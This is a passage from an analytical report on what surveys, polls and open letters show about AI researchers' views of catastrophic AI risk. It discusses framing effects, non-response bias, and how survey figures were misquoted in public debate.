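Alexander and his opponents both relied on eminent people, so it matters whether eminent researchers answer differently from others. Grace and colleagues found little sign that they do. Among all respondents, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56 percent of those whose work had more than 10,000 citations. The share was slightly lower, at 48 percent, among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5 percent among respondents in both universities and industry.

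Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher answers. On the extinction questions, the median was 9 percent for those who had thought a lot about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society, and 5 percent for those who had thought about it little or very little. As with Field's results, some respondents may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

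The same paper contains a much more striking comparison, which is probably a mistake. It reports that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot and 34 percent of those who had thought little gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10 percent. Those two groups alone would then include about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave 10 percent or more, so almost none of the 970 or so who had thought a moderate amount could have given that answer. Another table in the paper gives a median of 5 percent for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71 percent of them answered above 10 percent.

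Other experts gave lower figures for a narrower question. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The question excluded disempowerment and anything after that date. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Few AI experts took part, so their true median could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 10 percent. The superforecasters' answer is a reason to doubt that AI researchers are right about the danger, but it isn't evidence of what AI researchers believe.

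The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey remains the latest with published results. Grace led a fourth round in 2024 and wrote in July 2025, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that the results "should be out soon". In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described them as coming soon.

### What the wording does to the numbers

Answers to the extinction questions show a framing effect, a change caused by how a question is worded. In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. The first outcome is a case of the second, so it can't be more probable. Naming loss of control as the cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

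The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent because of a small difference in answers. In 2023, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent when the question mentioned inability to control AI, and 47 percent did when it mentioned AI advances in general. People are much more likely to write 5 or 10 than 7, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half of them write 10 or above. The gap of four percentage points could be due to chance in groups of this size. The share who gave 10 percent or more is a steadier guide to opinion than the median.

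Framing had a much larger effect on questions about timing. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible within fixed numbers of years. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

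The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group of respondents was asked about every occupation instead, which sounds like nearly the same question, but their forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, although the group asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

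These results are a strong reason not to use the answers as forecasts, as Grace and colleagues accept. They are a weaker reason to doubt the surveys as evidence of opinion, but someone whose estimate doubles when the question changes slightly probably had no settled estimate beforehand. A quotation such as "I'd say 5 percent" can have the same problem, and someone who reads only that quotation can't check whether a different wording of the question would have produced a different number.

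A more serious worry is that people who say 5 percent mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell almost a millionfold when the question gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

AI Impacts gives two replies that seem convincing. First, a researcher who thought the chance was 0.0001 percent and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Second, many respondents gave 10 percent or much more, which is hard to read as an attempt to express a tiny number. Some of those who wrote exactly 5 may still have meant only "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Nobody has tried the lightning version on a large group of AI researchers, so how far their answers would fall is unknown.

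It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes gives extinction only as an example, and the direct questions include disempowerment. In the FAQ, Grace notes that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and concedes that the share of the probability meant for literal extinction may be low. The data therefore don't support the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. They are better evidence about AI risk as defined in this report, which includes a permanent loss of human control.

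### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the UCL team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objected to asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that such questions treat them as having privileged access to the future and leave no room for them to describe risk in other ways. The team emailed a random selection of people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. This population was broader than that of the AI Impacts surveys, and included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

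The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in their own words. The team read all 3,718 answers and gave each up to three topic codes, such as "bias" or "privacy". The table lists the four most common codes, followed by the five that could involve AI risk.

| Code | The team's description, in brief | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or other people | 10.6% |
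| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Machines replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
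| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the 3.4 percent for existential risk, about 126 people, and call it a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers. But someone whose greatest worry was people losing control of advanced AI could easily have been counted under "alignment and control" instead. The five related codes total 12 percent.

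That figure is an upper limit, because one answer could receive two of these codes and be counted twice. The overlap is probably small. The four codes for how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8 percent, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 percent of answers had at least one of them. If the five codes related to AI risk overlap to a similar degree, about 11 percent of answers had at least one of those.

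Some of those answers had little to do with extinction or permanent loss of control. The example for "alignment and control" is a worry about leaving high-stakes decisions to AI without knowing that it shares our interests, which could apply to a bank's lending software. The example for "advanced AI" is only a description of artificial general intelligence as "the most interesting one". The share whose main worry was AI risk is probably between 3.4 and 12 percent.

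Even the upper estimate is only slightly above the largest single code, malicious use, at 10.6 percent. It would also be unfair to combine all the codes related to AI risk and compare the total with one code for something else. In a like-for-like count, worries about how people use AI were at least twice as common. One respondent whose answer the team coded as malicious use was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but about what people would do with far less capable systems.

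The UCL survey therefore gives the critics good evidence that AI risk is not what most researchers worry about most, but it doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about it. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam was the main coder and knew the answers well, but respondents had named only their biggest worry, and nobody had asked them whether the existential threat concerned them. Karanam also acknowledges that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

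Respondents' main worries about AI varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. About 51 percent agreed that it was, and 24 percent disagreed. Around 5 percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

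### How 5 percent and 3 percent can both be true

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95 percent chance that it will fill the next election with convincing misinformation. Asked what worries them most, this researcher may well say misinformation, because it is nearly certain, already happening and easy to picture. If every researcher held these views and answered this way, the median estimate of the probability of extinction would be 5 percent, but none would name extinction as their main worry.

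The same share of researchers could also name extinction as their main worry in a field with very different views. If 3 percent of researchers thought extinction was almost certain and the other 97 percent thought it was impossible, 3 percent would name it as their main worry, but the median probability would be zero. The share of researchers who worry most about extinction therefore can't be inferred from the median probability they give it, or vice versa.

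The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a direct test because it included both types of question. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six percent said that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73 percent said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The scenario in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh by the share of respondents who chose "extreme" concern.

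The respondents who gave a median 5 percent chance of disaster also ranked several everyday harms above it, much as the UCL respondents did, so the two surveys' results differ less than their authors' views do.

Another difference is that AI Impacts asked about extinction explicitly, while the UCL question didn't mention it. People who rarely think about a danger may still take it seriously when someone asks. Whether that counts as worry depends on the claim being made. A question about probability can test the claim that "many AI researchers think there is a serious chance of catastrophe". Testing whether "AI researchers lie awake thinking about extinction" requires an open question, and the answers to the UCL question contradict that claim.

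### From "not soon" to "not a threat"

Etzioni drew a conclusion about danger from a 2016 poll question about timing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his question to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers it has honoured, and 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, roughly an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in almost every field, and asked when they thought it would arrive.

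| Answer | Share of the 80 fellows |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni combined the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 percent of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. His article's title, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, went further, although the poll contained no question about whether superintelligence was a threat.

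Only the answer "never" rules out a threat from superintelligence. For the 67.5 percent of fellows who chose more than 25 years, the title depends on the unstated premise that something that far away can't be a threat. Few people would accept this about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 40 years, especially if deflecting it might take 30.

In their reply in MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". The title of Etzioni's article therefore counted one of the world's best-known worried researchers among the experts who saw no threat. Pinker later made much the same mistake about Russell, though unlike Etzioni he could cite some optimistic passages.

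The poll supports Etzioni's narrower conclusion, if that conclusion is only that the fellows did not expect superintelligence soon. This was a fair answer to anyone who said experts thought superintelligence was imminent. But "more than 25 years" covers both 26 years and 500, so the poll could not show whether the fellows thought preparation could wait.

Other results from the same year show that researchers can think a danger is both distant and real. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061, 45 years away, so most of them would presumably have chosen the third option in Etzioni's survey. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5 percent.

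Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced system may carry out a request literally and still not do what people meant, and asked whether this was an important problem. In 2023, 41 percent called it very important and another 13 percent placed it among the most important problems in the field. Fifty-seven percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today, so many evidently consider the problem serious without giving it the priority Russell does.

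Alexander's claim that both sides agreed on some early research looks stronger in light of these surveys than it did in 2015. The share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. The surveys defined safety research broadly, though, and their examples included making algorithms easier for people to understand as well as studying long-term existential risks.

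### Broader attitudes to AI

Surveys about AI's effects in general have found more optimism. In the UCL survey, 87 percent of researchers said that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9 percent said that the risks were greater. A 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors found that 72 percent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 percent were pessimistic. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 report on 1,013 AI experts, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the American public. Both groups wanted more regulation.

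These answers aren't evidence that researchers consider AI risk negligible. About a third of the 2023 AI Impacts respondents expected AI to do far more good than harm and still thought it had a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster.

In a study published in 2025, Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public, and used a statistical method to group people with similar views of AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results.

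| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists in the study saw both high risks and high benefits. A writer who collects quotations from "worried" and "unworried" researchers may leave these scientists out or quote only half of what they say, because they are hard to place in either group. The study covered AI's social impacts in general, so the high risks may not include extinction.

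Writers could also easily overstate the findings of the AAAI's 2025 survey of 475 respondents. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. This is an opinion about one route to the technology, and someone can hold it and still be worried, as Russell was when he told Pinker much the same about deep learning in 2020. When asked to choose, 77 percent preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. This suggests that they were cautious, but it doesn't show what they were cautious about.

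A question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gives the critics stronger support. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" came from misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said almost entirely and 44 percent said to a large extent, so more than half attributed the concerns largely to misunderstandings. The question didn't specify whose concerns or which ones, so respondents may have been thinking of the general public, and of fears about jobs or robots as much as extinction.

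### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language, and asked whether they agreed that it was plausible that decisions made by AI "could cause a catastrophe this century" that would be "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed.

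This result is the strongest evidence for the view that most of the field thinks otherwise, because respondents had to agree or disagree and nearly two-thirds disagreed with the statement. It is still compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher who gave catastrophe a 3 or 8 percent chance might reasonably call it implausible. The statement also excluded catastrophes less severe than nuclear war.

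Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how others in the field would answer, and some of the predictions were badly wrong. Respondents expected 47 percent to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. They also underestimated how many valued insights from linguistics and other disciplines. Even people who work in a field can evidently mistake the opinions they hear most for the most common ones.

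This weakens evidence that both sides used in 2015, when Ng and Russell each described what others in the field thought. Both may have reported their conversations accurately. But if researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views on a central technical dispute by 30 percentage points, their impressions of what colleagues think about AI risk are a poor substitute for surveying those colleagues.

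### How fast researchers want AI to advance

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, and more of them chose small changes in pace than large ones.

| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
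| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In one survey, slightly more respondents wanted faster AI progress (39 percent) than slower progress (35 percent), and 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The published totals don't show whether that 38 percent were mostly the same people who wanted slower progress. Someone may fear disaster but expect a slower pace to help only the least careful developers, or may want a slower pace to protect people's jobs.

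Researchers responding to the UCL survey in mid-2024 said whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". O'Donovan and colleagues report that those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were much more likely to agree than those who did not. Disagreeing with the statement doesn't necessarily mean wanting AI to slow down, because someone content with the current speed could also disagree.

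The newest result suggests a more cautious field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) covered a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Sandle's summary presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond "a small group of safety campaigners".

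If the respondents were similar to those of 2023, the share who wanted a slower pace would have risen from 35 percent to more than 50 percent in three years. But the summary doesn't give the sponsor, sample size, response rate or any description of who took part. The figure would be strong evidence of a shift in the field if it came from 3,000 conference authors, but almost none if it came from 100 people on a safety organisation's mailing list. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want slightly slower development with people who want it to end, and in 2023 six times as many researchers chose the mild option as the strong one.

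## Who answers the surveys and who does not

Surveys avoid the main fault of Alexander's list because their organizers invite researchers regardless of their opinions. But researchers choose whether to answer. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is, an error statisticians call non-response bias.

In each of the main surveys, most people invited did not answer. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some partial, from about 4,271 people contacted.

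| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| University College London, 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 (started) | 7.6% |

The 31 percent in the first row combines Müller and Bostrom's four groups, which had very different response rates. The rate was 65 percent at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 49 percent at the conference on philosophy and theory, 29 percent among the most-cited authors and 10 percent in the Greek association. The higher a group's response rate, the higher its average estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom attribute the differences in response rate to the conference participants knowing who was asking. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if people who took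 the danger seriously were more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

The UCL rate includes everyone who started the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues received 5,318 completed surveys and analysed 4,260, about 4.3 percent of the people they invited. AI Impacts compares its own 15 percent with UCL's 4 percent, but its own figure includes everyone who answered any question, while the UCL figure includes only the analysed responses. A fairer comparison is between the 14 percent of those invited who reached the last question of the AI Impacts survey and the 5.3 percent who completed UCL's, and the AI Impacts rate is still more than twice as high.

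The AI Impacts survey's response rate of 15 percent is ordinary for its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent, but about 10 percent was typical for surveys that invited more than 20,000 people. An ordinary response rate doesn't show that the answers are representative, because other large surveys may be biased too.

### How much bias would change the results

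Suppose that 40 percent of a survey's respondents are concerned, meaning that they give an outcome like extinction at least a 10 percent chance. This is close to what AI Impacts found in 2023. If concerned researchers were r times as likely to answer as the others, the true percentage in the field is

100 × (40 ÷ r) ÷ (40 ÷ r + 60)

If r is 1.5, 40 ÷ r is about 26.7, and 26.7 ÷ 86.7 is about 31 percent. The table shows the results for other values of r and the response rate each group must have had for the overall rate to be 15 percent.

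| Concerned researchers' likelihood of answering, relative to others | Response rate, concerned | Response rate, others | True share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| Equally likely | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 19.5% | 13% | 31% |
| 3 times as likely | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| 6 times as likely | 60% | 10% | 10% |

The top row describes a survey in which unconcerned people were 1.5 times as likely to answer as concerned people, so response bias could also make a survey understate the field's concern.

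Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed the case in which concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others in a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). He thought so large a difference was implausible in a survey presented as being about progress in AI. That seems right, since one in three concerned researchers would have had to answer an email that did not mention risk, compared with one in nine of everyone else. A ratio of 1.5 is much easier to believe.

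Without assumptions about the people who did not answer, the survey can only put bounds on the share of researchers who are concerned. Of every 100 people invited, 15 answered, of whom 6 were concerned and 9 were not. If none of the 85 others were concerned, the true share is 6 percent, and if all of them were, it is 91 percent. These bounds are 85 points apart because 85 percent of the people did not answer, and inviting more people at the same response rate would not narrow them. Even with a 60 percent response rate, which would be exceptional for a survey of this kind, the bounds would be 24 and 64 percent. The answers alone cannot rule out either extreme, but both are very unlikely. For the true share to be 6 percent, every concerned researcher among the 18,459 invited would have had to answer.

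Alexander's criteria excluded unworried researchers from his list. In the surveys, worried and unworried researchers probably respond at similar rates, though the true ratio is unknown. Even a survey with a poor response rate is therefore better evidence than his list of how common worry is among researchers.

Some findings would hold under more response bias than others. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If those people were just 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be slightly under half, so the claim that most researchers see at least a 5 percent chance could easily be wrong. The claim that a substantial minority see at least a 10 percent chance is safer. Even if that group were three times as likely to answer as the rest, its true share would be 18 percent.

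The UCL team's finding that few researchers worry most about existential risk is also fairly safe, despite the lower response rate. If the 3.4 percent who named it had been a third as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 10 percent. But critics who dismiss the AI Impacts results because only 15 percent of those invited answered can't consistently rely on the UCL results.

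### What is known about the people who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, gave a keynote speech at the conference on philosophy and theory but refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." In his view, any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. He would presumably have been among the sceptics had he answered, so his refusal is a clear example of someone staying out of a survey because of their opinion.

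Müller and Bostrom tried to get sceptics to answer their survey. They asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", and they kept terms such as "singularity" out of the questionnaire so that nobody would associate it with a particular camp. But their letter to the most-cited authors gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, where the results would appear, so a recipient who thought superintelligence was a silly idea could tell whose project this was.

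To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy and theory conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, two from the most-cited group and one from the conference. The two most-cited researchers expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group had. The third respondent's date for a 50 percent chance was 55 years later than the philosophy and theory group's median but nine years earlier than its mean, which a few very late dates had pulled up.

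Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but that the sample was too small for confidence. The check is also weak because they compared the three answers only on timing, so it gives no information about whether non-respondents were less worried about catastrophe. In addition, 25 of the 28 still did not answer, perhaps including anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus.

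AI Impacts made more effort to keep opinion from affecting who took part. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But the emails named some of the team and their affiliations, and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have found out more. Grace and colleagues also tested payment on two pilot groups, each 5 percent of the addresses. The group that was offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than the group that was offered nothing, so the researchers offered everyone $50 to take the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Payment helps because it gives people a reason to answer that has little to do with their views on AI.

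In the 2023 survey, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. According to AI Impacts, about 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them were unconcerned, counting them would lower a figure of 40 percent concerned to 34 percent. Any larger bias would have to come from people who never opened the survey.

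Researchers have compared respondents with non-respondents in at least three surveys. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as likely to answer as the average person invited. The figure was 66 percent for women, 69 percent for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84 percent for people in Asia.

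The earlier surveys also missed many senior people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 AI Impacts survey, reports that non-respondents had an average of 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Two papers on the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), used a sample of 446 non-respondents. *Skilled and Mobile* reports that respondents were more likely to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, a measure of a researcher's publications and citations.

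Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. She told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to make themselves heard.

She was right that junior people were overrepresented, but this probably made little difference to the results on extinction. The highly cited and industry researchers who answered in 2023 gave much the same estimates as everyone else. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 percent on the extinction questions, twice the figure for North America and Europe, so a survey with more of them would have found slightly more concern.

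All these comparisons can detect bias only if it is linked to the characteristics they cover. Two professors at the same university might have the same age, sex and number of citations, but one thinks talk of extinction is nonsense and deletes the invitation, while the other is worried and answers it. If this happened across the field, the respondents would match the non-respondents on every characteristic that Grace and colleagues measured, and the survey would still exaggerate the field's concern.

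AI Impacts also notes that only 10.3 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is a rough upper limit on how many were committed to AI safety. Even if all of them were concerned, removing them would only lower the share of concerned respondents from, say, 40 percent to 33 percent. People who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5 percent median as respondents overall, so AI Impacts concludes that highly concerned people are not responsible for that median.

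Leaving out the enthusiasts is a good way to answer the charge that they dominated the survey, but it does less to address the concern that sceptics stayed away, because it can't add the views of people who didn't respond. Some sceptics certainly did take part, since a quarter of respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who did not want to take part to say why. Twelve replied, out of tens of thousands, and two said they expected such research to do harm, including by building support for slowing AI down and by drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, suggests that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have such motives, though she doubts it is that many. If 10 percent did, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 40 percent would fall only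 to about 37 percent. But twelve replies are a tiny sample, and people who object to a survey may not tell its organisers.

A better test would be to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and get nearly all of them to answer one question about extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that it could estimate the bias by paying some people much more than $50 to respond. Nobody has published such a test for AI researchers.

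### Objections to the questions and the funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as in previous years. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of particular risks instead, and doubted that most respondents were doing it.

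Dietterich's refusal is the same kind of evidence as Dreyfus's. The neutral invitation could not prevent it, because he disliked the questions themselves. But the data do include answers from Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who also disliked the questions. He later regretted answering because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

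The objection about the assumption has some force. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if they do, has an overall estimate of 5 percent but should answer 10 percent when told to assume that the machines will exist. But the questions that asked directly about extinction from future AI advances did not include this assumption, so it can't have produced their median, which was also 5 percent.

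Asking about extinction at all may also make it seem more likely. AI Impacts points out that the survey asked half of the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. No survey can measure opinion on extinction without mentioning it.

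Other critics distrust the organisation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, lists its backers in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was its fiscal sponsor, and much of its money came from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI risk. Weiss-Blatt compares the organisation's work on AI safety to an anti-vaccine activist's research on vaccine safety.

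AI Impacts replies that it has little incentive to please its funders because money for such work has been easy to find. This is not very reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because funders like the results. Its better argument is that it spent much of the money, about $100,000, on paying respondents to reduce non-response bias, which would be odd if the funders wanted that bias.

Sponsors can influence what a survey asks and how its authors describe the results, so readers have good reason to check both. AI Impacts makes this possible by publishing its questions and anonymised answers. Weiss-Blatt used that data in her criticism, which was strongest against the people who had quoted the survey.

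### The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction

In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers of the New York Times to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a crash. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), they wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half had given at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems. Harris and Raskin also cited the survey three times in a widely shared talk, *The AI Dilemma*.

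The following month, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, shortened the claim further. He stated twice in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction.

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 162 of the 738 respondents answered the version of the extinction question that mentioned inability to control AI, and half of them (81) put the probability at 10 percent or more. Among the 149 who answered the version about AI advances in general, the median was only 5 percent.

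Harari and colleagues therefore made three mistakes. They implied that all 700 people had answered the question. They left out the inability to control AI, so their sentence described the version of the question with the lower median. And they described the respondents as top academics and researchers behind the leading companies, when the respondents were people who had published papers at two machine learning conferences, some of them students. Tegmark left out disempowerment and described half of the respondents to one question as half of all AI researchers.

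Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who checked the claim, noted that only 81 people had given 10 percent or more. Techdirt quotes her count and adds that it is quite a stretch to turn 81 people into half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers. The count is correct, but comparing it with the size of the field is misleading, because a random sample of 162 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points whether the field had 10,000 members or a million. The real problem is how the sample was formed, since these 162 people came from two conferences and from the 17 percent who chose to respond.

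The rebuttals also introduced a misleading number. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted and reported a response rate of 4 percent. The relevant response rate was 17 percent. Sundin's figure counts everyone who did not answer the question as having declined to, but AI Impacts had put it to only some of the respondents, chosen at random. If a pollster gives each of 1,000 respondents one of five questions, about 200 people will answer each question, and the other 800 have not refused to answer it. Random assignment makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

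Sundin was right that campaigners had picked the question with the higher median, and that "over 700" was the wrong number. But the result held up in 2023, when AI Impacts repeated the question with about four times as many respondents and 51 percent of them gave a probability of 10 percent or more.

An accurate version of the claim would have been almost as striking. In 2022, 48 percent of the 559 researchers who answered the broader question about long-run effects gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about AI risk, uses this figure and correctly attributes it to "respondents". But it describes them as 738 conference attendees, and 738 is the number who answered any part of the survey.

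## Open letters and public warnings as evidence of researchers' views

The number of signatures on an open letter or public warning is the minimum number of people who were willing to put their names to its text in public. Like petitions in other sciences, it can't show what share of a field agrees, because there is usually no list of people who could have signed, and people can only sign or stay silent. Even a survey with a 15 percent response rate starts from a list of possible respondents. The number of signatures also doesn't show why people signed.

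### Three letters that asked for different things

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the three best-known letters in March 2023. The Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that May. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
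|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war | US support for an international effort to build the means of slowing automated AI development |
| Who could sign | Anyone | AI scientists and other notable figures | Employees of companies building the most advanced AI |
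| Signatures | More than 50,000 within two months | More than 350 at first | 1,134 on the first day |
| AI researchers among them | Unknown, but hundreds of researchers and people in industry signed before publication | Listed apart from other public figures | Unknown, because many signers gave no job title |

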